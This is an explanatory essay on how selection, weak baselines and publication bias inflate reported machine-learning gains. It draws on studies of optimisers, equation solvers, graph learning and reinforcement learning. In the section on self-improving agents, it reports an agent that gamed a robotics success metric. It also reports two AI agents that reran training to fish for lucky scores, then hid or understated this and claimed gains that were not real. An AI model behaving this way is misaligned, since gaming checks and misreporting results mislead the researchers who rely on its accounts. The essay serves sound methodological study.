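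Sauer takes the idea of a hidden hyperparameter from Ullmann and colleagues. The tree's inventors might try three rules for choosing questions, keep the one that works best on their five data sets, and describe it in the paper as part of the method. The rule then doesn't appear as a setting that users can adjust, and readers never learn that the inventors tried two others. If the inventors had left the rule as an adjustable setting, a referee might have asked whether they had tuned it on the test data.

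These demonstrations show that false successes are possible, but not how often they happen, because the researchers in each one set out to produce them. Direct evidence from normal research is scarce, since authors seldom publish the results they discarded. Challenges, in which organisers test submitted methods on data that the developers have not seen, provide some. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, which concerns programs that detect Alzheimer's disease, describes a dementia challenge with 29 entries in which all the entrants had overestimated the accuracy of their own programs, by almost 20 percentage points on average. In another challenge, on a different task, performance had been overestimated for 46 of 48 submissions.

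These figures probably exaggerate the bias in ordinary papers. Entrants who know that an independent test is coming may worry less about their own estimates, and the new patients may have differed from those on whom the entrants developed their programs. Overestimates also don't always distort comparisons, since the ranking would still be correct if every method's accuracy were 20 points too high. They favor the new method when its accuracy is overestimated more than its competitors', which is likely if researchers developed it on the test data and took the competitors from a software library.

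The same work suggests a way to look for selection across a literature. Studies with more patients can train better programs, so they should report higher accuracy. If smaller studies report higher accuracy, selection is a likely cause, because their results are noisier and selection inflates noisy results most.

### AI agents that revise methods against a benchmark

AI agents can now carry out this process without a human developer. In what some researchers call recursive self-improvement, an agent proposes changes to an AI system, often itself, scores them on a benchmark and keeps those that raise the score. This fits the method to the benchmark's design faster than any human could. The agent also leaves a complete log, so researchers can count the attempts and test every accepted change on new data.

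In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate what the log would look like if the agent tried 99 changes that made no difference and accepted a change whenever the score beat the previous best. With the original system counted as the first score, the *i*-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/*i*, so the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. The final score exceeds the first by 2.51 standard deviations on average, which is the factor for *n* = 100 in the table above. An observer would see a rising curve with about four improvements, though none of the changes had any effect. Chen and colleagues present this as a reference point, not an estimate for real systems, whose errors on shared tasks are correlated.

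Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran such a process on a task where real improvement was possible. A language model revised a classifier that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds it proposed up to eight changes, for example to the hyperparameters or the choice of input variables, and a fixed rule decided whether to accept one. The rule used the same evaluation set of 2,000 cases throughout. Sun and colleagues then measured the true effect of each accepted change on 50,000 other cases, and called an acceptance false if the change had brought no improvement there. They repeated this 30 times for each rule. Some of the results were:

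| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True final gain (points) | Overstatement of final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the candidates | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Search from a pool of the best versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Significance test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Same test, corrected for 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
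| REUSE, the new rule | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Under the two rules that simply followed the scores, about one accepted change in five was useless or harmful, yet the final gain was mostly real. With the first rule, the evaluation set showed a gain of about 7.5 points when the true gain was 7.0. The overstatement was small relative to the gain because the starting classifier left much room for improvement and the 2,000 evaluation cases measured performance fairly precisely. In a mature field, where true gains may be a fraction of a point, an overstatement of the same size could account for the whole reported improvement. Increasing the evaluation set to 10,000 cases cut the overstatement from 0.43 to 0.15 points, but reduced the number of false acceptances only from 75 to 71.

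Sun and colleagues distinguish three causes of false acceptances: the rule picks the best of several candidates in each round, it has many chances to err over 200 rounds, and later candidates build on what earlier scores revealed about the evaluation set. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests address only the first two. Under REUSE, the agent sees whether each change was accepted but not the scores. It can therefore learn about the evaluation set only through the sequence of decisions, and the rule is made strict enough to account for every possible sequence.

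REUSE is Sun and colleagues' own method, and its strong results come from the paper that introduces it. Several of the competing rules are their own adaptations of other groups' systems. The ordinary correction for 1,600 tests also led to no false acceptances with either size of evaluation set, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent's learning from earlier scores caused much harm beyond the other two causes. The case for REUSE in this experiment is that it avoided false acceptances without giving up most of the real gain. With 10,000 cases, its gain was only slightly larger than the ordinary correction's, at 7.19 points against 6.90.

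Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 54 of them (60%), the authors tested the final system on tasks they had not used to choose the changes, the settings or the version to report. Fourteen studies used the same tasks for selection and for the final test, and nine reported no test beyond the development tasks. The other 13 held out only some of the tasks or didn't make the separation clear. The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding of the studies, and in a random sample that a human also coded, the share was 45%. Where the two disagreed in that sample, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases.

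Some of the audited studies allow a comparison between development tasks and new ones. A coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its revisions. On two other sets of programming tasks it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, about a quarter to a third as much, although differences between the task sets may explain some of the gap. In a project called Athanor, researchers rescored 23 of the best candidates with new seeds. In 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, as expected if luck had helped those candidates get chosen.

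An agent can fit a method to a benchmark by exploiting a fault in the metric, as well as by luck. In a robotics project that Chen and colleagues describe, the evaluation program counted a reach as successful if the robot arm came within a certain distance of its target. The agent learned to stop the arm exactly at that distance. Its changes kept passing the tests, but in 123 rounds the robot never completed the actual task. Adding more test cases would not have helped, because every new case would have had the same fault.

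*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents had to invent a technique for training language models that would beat a strong baseline, and also write up their work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model during training).

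Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the metrics. Sol didn't mention them. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its technique had produced none. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. That figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for the method's slower training and left out what fell outside the task. Both agents also described their techniques as more novel than they were, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on.

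The logs show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open whether the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Two agents working on one task also provide little evidence of how common the behaviour is.

### Why honest researchers do it too

Human developers leave no such logs, and most of them probably don't fish for results on purpose. Sauer points to a general human tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence in line with one's hopes. Each decision is often reasonable on its own. For example, researchers might change a setting because a program crashes on one data set, or cut the results that seem least interesting to meet a journal's page limit.

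Even correcting errors can bias a comparison. Suppose the tree's inventors are surprised by its poor result on data set 4. They find that one of the measurements was in the wrong units, correct it and run the tree again. If the tree had won, they would have had no reason to check. With nearest neighbours, they may check a suspiciously good result more carefully than a bad one. Every correction is right, but most of the errors left in the study favour the tree.

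Developing a method also requires testing early versions on some data, and researchers rarely record these informal tests. When they reuse the same data sets in the published comparison, they have already fitted the method to that data. They may not know how many versions they tried, in which case they can't correct for it.

The best-of-*n* formula can apply even when no team selects anything. If many teams each test one new method once, and only those with good results publish, readers see only the best of many results.

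Researchers can bias a comparison even when they have no favourite method. Nießl and colleagues point out that researchers conducting a neutral comparison may hope for an exciting result, such as a clear winner instead of vague tendencies. If they try several metrics and report the one that separates the methods most clearly, they will exaggerate the differences between methods.

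## Weak and poorly tuned competing methods

A new method can also win because its competitors do badly. In the invented comparison with nearest neighbours, the tree's inventors could have set *k* to 1, so that each prediction depends on a single patient, who may be unusual. Even if they reported every data set and every run, and the tree's error rates were correct, part of its lead would come from the poor choice of *k*. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that authors typically pick the competing methods themselves and score them again alongside their own.

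A comparison can be unfair to competing methods by leaving out the strongest one, using poor implementations, tuning them less than the authors' own method, or comparing methods at unequal accuracy or compute.

A comparison of many methods can look thorough to readers even when it omits an old or simple method that would have performed best. Graph learning, for example, deals with linked items such as web pages. A multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, ignores the links and processes each item separately. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) compared the best published perceptron result for each data set with the results in papers on graph learning. On Cornell, a widely used data set, the perceptron beat every other kind of method in 57.3% of the papers.

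Comparing against a poor implementation can produce a large false gain in speed. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) describes an AI agent that speeds up small programs for graphics chips. Its best program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the agent started from, and both measurements are correct.

Speed comparisons can also mislead when methods are run at different levels of accuracy. A numerical equation solver can give a rough answer quickly or a precise one slowly. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) note in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* that timing a solver's rough answer against its own precise one could suggest a speedup of orders of magnitude.

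### Errors that nobody looks for

Researchers who check their data more closely after a disappointing result will mostly correct the errors that hurt their own method. The imbalance is probably larger with software, because they wrote one of the programs and downloaded the other. If their own method scores far below expectations, they go through the code until they find out why, but they have less reason to be surprised when a competing method does poorly, and they may not know the program well enough to see that something is wrong.

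A technical fault can look like a weakness of the method. In Chen's project, a default setting cut off a language model's replies after 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). Of 148 calls to the model, 97.3% hit this limit, and 82 of 98 programs arrived malformed. Judging by the scores, the model seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and only the log of calls revealed the cause. Chen had good reason to check the log because the experiment depended on that model. If the model had been a competing method in someone else's paper, the low score might well have been published. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because faults that nobody looks for go unrecorded.

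### What a larger tuning budget buys

The effect of unequal tuning is easier to quantify. Suppose a method's score varies across its settings with a standard deviation of 1 point and roughly follows a normal distribution. By the best-of-*n* formula, the best of 50 random settings then beats a single random setting by about 2.2 points on average. A researcher could compare two copies of the same method, trying 50 settings for one and only one for the other, and report a clear win.

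The table gives the average false lead of a method with 50 settings over an identical method with fewer. The last column assumes that scores are spread evenly between a worst and a best value, with the same standard deviation, which may be more realistic for a method whose performance has a ceiling.

| Settings tried for the competing method | False lead, normal distribution | False lead, even spread |
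|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Authors who can't run a full search over settings for every competing method can still remove most of the bias by trying a few settings for each.

When a paper reports the luckiest of several noisy results, the lead shrinks on new data. A lead from unequal tuning may not shrink, because some settings really are better than others. A second team that copies the settings for both methods from the paper will find the same gap, and may take this as confirmation that one method is better even though the gap comes from the tuning.

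Authors usually run competing methods with the software's default settings, which someone presumably chose carefully, but perhaps for quite different data. The new method also has defaults, but its developers usually chose them while working on the data sets in the paper.

Equal tuning is also hard to define. If a benchmark tries 50 settings of every method, a method with one sensitive hyperparameter will come close to its best performance, but a method with eight may not. The results may describe well what a user with a limited budget would get, though some people would call the comparison unfair to the second method. The alternative is to tune every method until it stops improving, which takes far more computation.

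Several groups have tuned old methods properly and found less progress than had been reported. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues compared generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other to produce images, and found that most variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning. In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommender systems. They reproduced seven, and simple methods such as nearest neighbours often beat six of those. In 2020 Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found that newer methods in metric learning, where a network learns to place similar images close together, were only marginally better than much older ones.

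### Optimisers for language models

The most detailed evidence on tuning concerns optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. The standard choice for language models is AdamW. A parameter's gradient measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error, and AdamW uses running averages of the gradient and its square to set the size and direction of each step. The learning rate scales all the steps, and a setting called weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly each time. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, can account for more than 95% of a model's training cost, so an optimiser that halved the cost of pretraining could save almost half the total.

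*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) lists new optimisers with claimed speedups over AdamW of mostly 1.4 to 2 times. Yet hardly any developers of large models had switched from AdamW, with the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 as the notable exception. Wen and colleagues suspected that the papers claiming these speedups had compared against a poorly tuned AdamW. Several had trained AdamW with settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a model from 2020. For a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast as in that recipe, which matches the largest speedups claimed for the new optimisers.

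Speed here means the amount of text needed to reach a given loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Wen and colleagues trained AdamW on different amounts of text *D* and fitted a curve to its final loss:

*L*(*D*) = *αD*^(−*B*) + *β*.

If another optimiser reaches some loss with *D*₁ tokens and the curve says that AdamW needs *D*₂, the speedup is *D*₂/*D*₁.

Such ratios magnify small tuning errors, because loss falls very slowly as training computation increases. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that if loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 2/0.05 = 40% in computation. A baseline whose loss is 2% too high would therefore inflate its competitor's speedup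 by a factor of about 1.4.

#### How the tuning worked

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. The tuning had three phases.

In the first phase, they began with settings close to those in each optimiser's own paper. For each hyperparameter in turn, they tried every value on a grid while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change helped. In one AdamW example, the starting loss was 3.298. A longer warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises from zero, reduced it to 3.282, and a smaller batch size reduced it further to 3.263. Together, these changes lowered the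 loss by about 1%, equivalent to roughly a fifth of the computation by Qiu and colleagues' rule, even though the starting settings were already reasonable.

They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of training text. Doing the same for larger combinations would have taken too much compute, so in the second phase they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed between combinations. AdamW had four of these, and Muon, one of its main rivals, had one. In the third phase they fitted a formula that predicts each of these hyperparameters from model size and amount of text, and used it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the lowest it found.

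A search that changes one hyperparameter at a time can miss a better combination that requires changing two together. The procedure also doesn't give every optimiser the same number of runs, but it applies the same stopping rule to all of them and tunes the competing method as carefully as the new ones.

The best values differed widely between optimisers. For weight decay, they were about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Fixing such a setting at the same value for all methods may therefore favour whichever method that value suits, even though this looks even-handed.

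#### What remained of the speedups

After tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were Muon, Soap and Kron, which treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix and transform the gradient by matrix multiplication. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, while optimisers that treat each parameter separately were less than 1.2 times as fast on average. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best optimisers were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and their advantage no longer showed in tests of what the models could do. The model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten tests, and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%.

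Wen and colleagues also looked for the source of individual claims:

| Optimiser | Claimed speedup | Speedup after tuning AdamW | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | None of note below 0.5 billion parameters | A fault in shuffling the training text held AdamW to a low learning rate |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for its type | Similar AdamW baseline to Sophia's |
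| Muon, in Kimi's tests | 2 | 1.3, falling to 1.1 | Low learning rate for AdamW; some comparisons before training had finished |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 | Small difference; its authors had tuned AdamW separately |

Soap's claim was the most accurate, and its paper is one of the few with a separate search for AdamW's settings. With so few papers, this proves little, but it is what one would expect if weak tuning caused most of the exaggeration.

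Even a careful team can end up with a weak baseline, as happened with Sophia. The Sophia team searched for AdamW's best learning rate, but their software didn't fully randomise the order of the training text. This made training unstable at high learning rates, so the search settled on a low one. Other papers then used similar AdamW baselines. The first version of the MARS paper even reported that AdamW did much better at a higher learning rate. Three of the four people who reported the Sophia fault, Hall, Ma and Liang, had co-written the Sophia paper, so the finding went against their own interests.

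#### Why the order changes during training

Some papers compared optimisers partway through training, which saves money but can rank them wrongly. Training usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it towards zero. While the rate is high, the model takes long steps that make progress but keep overshooting, so its loss stays higher than it would with short steps. Once the rate falls, the overshooting fades and the loss drops. An optimiser that takes shorter effective steps overshoots less, so it can have a lower loss midway through training even when the other has made more progress and will overtake it by the end.

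Wen and colleagues saw different optimisers' loss curves cross several times while the learning rate was falling. Changing the weight decay could speed up early progress but leave the model stuck at a higher loss. They therefore recommend comparing optimisers only at the end of training. The ranking also depended on the length of training, with Muon best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount of text but behind Soap and Kron at eight times.

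#### How far to trust the remaining gain

At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, Muon's final loss was 2.748 and AdamW's was 2.752. This difference of 0.004 is barely larger than the 0.003 gap between the predicted and best settings in the check on AdamW, so a 1.1-times speedup is close to the smallest this tuning could detect. Nobody ran an equally thorough search for the competing optimizers at that size, and Qiu and colleagues, who scaled the settings differently, report a steady speedup of about 1.4 times.

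The speedups are also measured in training text, not time. Multiplying matrices makes each training step slower, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good software keeps this overhead below 10%. When a method saves only about 10% of the text, even that overhead could cancel most of the saving. Ranganath (2026) points out in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimisers, that the best method can depend on whether one compares progress per token, progress per hour or memory use.

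This study's lead author has since introduced a method of his own. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) present Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and each update. They again measured a gain of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, and 20 to 30% for Muon with Hyperball. Their results on a public benchmark that counts training steps suggest some caution. Hyperball reduced the steps AdamW needed from 5,625 to 4,875, but a version of Muon described as tuned in the benchmark's log needed 3,325 steps with or without it, and the loss differed by less than 0.001. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) adds that short runs like those in this family of benchmarks can give an incomplete picture of speedups over longer training.

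A well-tuned AdamW also competes well with newer optimisers on other kinds of model. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimisers on four tasks for diffusion models, which generate images, text or molecules by gradually removing noise. No optimiser beat AdamW on two of the tasks once it was tuned as carefully as the others. The gains over AdamW were tiny on the third task, and two of the newer optimisers won by a clear margin on the fourth. The models had at most 137 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

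### Learned and numerical equation solvers

In physics, weak baselines have exaggerated results by much more than a factor of two. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change in space and time. Standard numerical solvers divide space into a grid and compute the solution step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks on these solvers' output, hoping to get a good enough answer faster.

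McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair test of this claim. A paper should compare the solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time, and it should use a numerical method that is efficient for the equation. Authors often break the first rule by timing their network against the solver that produced its training data. That solver ran on a fine grid to make the data accurate. If the network's answers are less accurate, the solver could have matched them on a coarser grid in much less time.

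McGreivy and Hakim's search, which ended in April 2023, found 82 papers that compared a learned solver's speed with a numerical one on equations related to fluids. Of these, 76 claimed that the learned solver was better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, two might have, and 14 made a fair comparison. When they were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, they gave it the benefit of the doubt. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains. Three papers used a stronger baseline in the main text than in the abstract.

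They then repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least a hundred times as fast as the old one. In seven, it beat the learned solver. Five of the ten were:

| Equation | Change to the numerical baseline | Learned solver in the original paper | Learned solver in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | Other method, on a 7 × 7 grid instead of 64 × 64 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
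| Transport by a steady flow | Other method, with 13 grid cells instead of 100 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (another paper) | More efficient method | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | Lower-order version of the same method | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | Direct solution instead of repeated approximation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

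The first row shows how much the accuracy rule matters. A grid of 7 × 7 cells was enough to match the network's accuracy. The network was still faster, but the original claim overstated its speedup by a factor of more than a hundred.

The ten papers are not a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited work and on simple geometries in one or two dimensions, where numerical methods are strongest. They also know numerical methods better than most people who train networks, so their reruns reflect what an expert can get from a baseline. However, the comparisons leave out the computation needed to produce training data and train the network, which favors the learned solvers.

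McGreivy and Hakim blame the inefficient baselines partly on a lack of expertise. Even people who have developed numerical methods for years find it hard to predict which method will be fastest on a given equation, and numerical analysts publish few benchmarks. They blame the comparisons at unequal accuracy more on researchers' usual freedom in setting up comparisons, combined with a preference for positive results, and they suspect that many negative results are never published.

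Other researchers have since looked at the costs that these comparisons leave out. Let a numerical solution cost *c*, and let the network be *s* times as fast once trained. If training uses *N* numerical solutions and costs a further *T*, the network has paid for itself after *Q* queries, where

*Q* = (*N* + *T*/*c*) / (1 − 1/*s*).

*Q* is always greater than *N*, so a network trained on 1,000 solutions saves nothing until it has produced more than 1,000 new ones. Raising the advertised speedup *s* from 10 to 1,000 directly lowers *Q* by only about 10%, though a faster network will often take less compute to train as well.

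In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many queries a Fourier neural operator, a well-known type of network, must answer before it saves time overall on a standard problem of flow through porous material. With 1,000 training solutions and a 64 × 64 grid, it took about 30,000 queries. On a 512 × 512 grid it took about 900,000, because the network became slower while a coarse numerical solution was still accurate enough to match it. They also calculated that the 440-fold speedup per query in the original paper's showcase application fell to about 1.5-fold once all the computation was included. A learned solver may still be worthwhile for someone who needs a million solutions of similar problems.

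In their reruns, one other network had errors 1.8 to 40 times as large as reported on every non-trivial case. But their own version of the Fourier neural operator did better than the published results, with errors 0.6 to 0.7 times as large.

Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical PDE Solvers Outperform Neural PDE Solvers*, tested accuracy instead of speed. They built a numerical solver that learns an equation's unknown coefficients from data, and its errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of several neural networks. However, they were testing their own method on equations from the family it can represent. The solver already contained the general form of the equation, whereas the networks had to learn everything from the data. The result still matters for choosing baselines, because a user who knows the general form would have no reason to discard it.

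A comparison can also be unfair to numerical methods in a way the two rules don't fully cover. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) warns against uncritically comparing a network trained for one equation, one geometry and one range of conditions with a general-purpose numerical library. The library has to handle many problems, which makes it slower. A numerical program written for the same narrow task would be a closer match.

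### Better results already in print

Rerunning competing methods is laborious, but a reader can sometimes spot a weak baseline by checking what other papers report for the same method. Ritzert did this across graph learning, using language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 data sets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than one that another paper had already published for the same method on the same data set.

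Many of the gaps were large. Ritzert measured each as a share of the distance between the method's reported score and the best score of any method on that data set:

|reported score − best published score for the method| / |reported score − best score of any method|.

If one paper reports 70% accuracy for a competitor, another reports 76%, and the best method reaches 80%, the first paper's lower figure accounts for 6 of the 10 points between the competitor and the best method, a share of 6/10. This share was at least one half in 38.5% of cases, so a reader of those papers would have thought the competitor at least twice as far behind the best method as it was.

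The 67.1% figure probably overstates how many papers have a seriously weak baseline. A paper counts if just one of its results falls short, and papers often contain dozens. On the worst data set, 29.6% of individual results fell short. Ritzert tested for significance at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, and counted any difference as significant where neither paper gave a standard deviation.

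Mismatched protocols may explain another part. Two papers can split the same data set differently into training and test cases, or compute the score differently, which makes their numbers incomparable. Ritzert excluded obvious mismatches but concedes that it is hard even for people to tell whether two results are compatible. Choosing the best published value also makes the standard stricter than it seems, because the best of many competent runs is partly due to luck. The same applies to the perceptron on the Cornell data, where Ritzert used the best result from any year.

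The shortfalls were less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of data sets with a public list of the best results. Ritzert suggests this is because authors can easily look up how well a competing method should perform. But the benchmark also prescribes how to divide the data and compute the score, so fewer differences in how papers test methods could explain why the shortfalls were rarer.

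### Starting models in reinforcement learning

Sometimes the competing method is the same system before the new method is applied. In reinforcement learning for language models, a model answers many questions, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earned a reward, usually for a correct answer. Papers on this technique compare the model's test scores before and after training. If the first score understates what the model could already do, the gain from training will look larger than it is.

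Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind in 2025. Most of them reported a score for the starting model well below what its developers had reported or other groups had measured in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues suspected mundane causes, such as an unsuitable prompt format, a program that failed to recognise correct answers, a poor choice of temperature (which controls randomness in the output), or a limit that cut answers short.

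One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had caused surprise by reporting that even random rewards improved a model's mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from rewards for correct answers. The paper gave the model's starting score as about 49%, but the model had scored 64.3% in a standardised test and about 64% in two other papers. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be about 6 and 14 points.

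That subtraction assumes that better testing would leave the trained model's score unchanged. In the comments on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the forum version of the analysis, a reader objected that better testing might add the same 15 points to both scores, leaving the gains intact. Only a test of both models under identical conditions could settle this, and Chandak and colleagues couldn't run one because, as far as they knew, the papers' authors hadn't released the trained models. The reader concluded only that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims.

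The *Spurious Rewards* team replied in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that the starting score depends heavily on the prompt. Meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4%, and did better than both the developers' default prompt and the one from the standardised test. This makes it hard to call any single score the correct baseline. But the result also supports the critics' main point, because changing the prompt without any training had nearly the same effect as training with random rewards. If researchers treat the prompt as a setting to tune, they should tune it for the starting model too.

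The number of attempts and the length of answers allowed to a model are also settings of this kind. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives three reasons why many reported gains remain poorly validated: unequal budgets for the trained model and its baseline, a greater readiness to guess instead of abstaining, and test questions that had already appeared in the training data.

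## How the demand for new and better methods filters what is published

Poor tuning and a convenient choice of data distort individual studies. The literature as a whole can mislead even when every team runs one fair experiment, because teams that find an improvement are more likely to publish than teams that don't. This is called publication bias. A related problem, outcome reporting bias, occurs when authors publish a study but report mainly the results that favour their method. Good results can also help a method when reviewers judge the paper and when other researchers decide what to cite.

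In their 2013 survey, Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight teams get disappointing results and drop it. The ninth finds a significant improvement by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it wins on the data at hand. Only these two publish, so readers see two independent teams agree that the idea works. Boulesteix and colleagues call the story a caricature, and add that real examples are hard to give because the failures stay unpublished. Separate teams do arrive at similar ideas. In *Position*, their paper in favor of publishing more failures, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) give the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two influential image-recognition networks that different groups developed in parallel.

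### The arithmetic of the filter

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas for new methods, and 100 of them are really better than the existing methods. The tests detect 80% of the real improvements, but also find an improvement in 5% of the ideas that are no better. If researchers publish every success and no failure, readers see 80 real improvements and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so 64% of the published successes are real. This can happen without any cheating, since 5% is the usual false-positive rate of a significance test.

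Flexible choices of data sets, metrics and settings raise the rate of false successes. At 20%, there are 180 false successes alongside the same 80 real ones, and the real share falls to 31%. In general, if a share *π* of ideas is really better, tests detect a share *d* of these, and a share *f* of the other ideas succeeds falsely, then the real share of published successes is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

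With *d* fixed at 80%, this gives:

| Ideas that are really better | Real share of published successes if *f* = 5% | Real share if *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 64% | 31% |
| 30% | 87% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% |

All these rates are assumptions. The result depends heavily on what share of ideas are good, so the same research habits do more harm in a field that has used up its easy improvements. The study by Buchka and colleagues allows a rough check for one field, the correction of methylation data. New methods there won 64.3% of the comparisons in later papers. If the truly better methods had won every time and the others half the time, 29% of the new methods would have been truly better. The true share was probably higher, since even a better method loses some comparisons.

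In the same model, with a false-success rate of 20%, ten tests of a useless idea produce two successes on average, as in the story of the ten teams. Each success multiplies the odds that the idea works by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4. A reader who initially gives the idea a 10% chance of working, sees the two papers and assumes that nobody else has tried it would raise that chance to 64%. A reader who also knew of the eight unpublished failures would lower it to about 1 in 37,000. Real failures are weaker evidence than this, because several teams may have failed for the same reason, such as a bug in a program they all used.

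A filter that favours successful results also favours loose experiments. Suppose half of all teams work strictly, with a false-success rate of 5%, and half work flexibly, with a rate of 20%. For every 125 successes from the strict teams, there will be 260 from the flexible ones, who will write 68% of the published papers while doing half of the research. Boulesteix, Stierle and Hapfelmeier made this point in 2015. Karl and colleagues describe the 2015 paper as the first attempt to formalise publication bias for research on computational methods. It defines publication bias as successful studies being more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones with equally sensible ideas and equally sound designs.

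### What authors leave out

Unpublished failures are hard to count. Boulesteix, Stierle and Hapfelmeier tried to count them for one narrow question, whether random forests can reveal which pairs of variables act jointly on an outcome. They searched the literature and emailed 67 researchers to ask about unpublished attempts, but only 28 replied. The pilot study produced a list of obstacles but no estimate. For example, researchers often abandon a disappointing project before the results are complete, and it can be unclear whether two attempts by overlapping groups count as one or two.

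In the literature on learned equation solvers, McGreivy and Hakim found only four papers in which a learned solver lost to a numerical one and two with similar or mixed results, compared with the 76 in which it won. They also looked at 400 papers that cite a well-known work on the subject. Of the 232 abstracts that mention how a method performed, 220 (94.8%) mention only positive results, 12 mention both positive and negative ones, and none mentions only negative ones.

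McGreivy and Hakim consider this rate of positive results unusually high compared with other sciences. The count doesn't explain why so few failures appear. Authors may have abandoned them or reported them only in the main text, or there may have been few to report. Abstracts also advertise papers, and people who cite a successful method may be more optimistic about the approach than other researchers.

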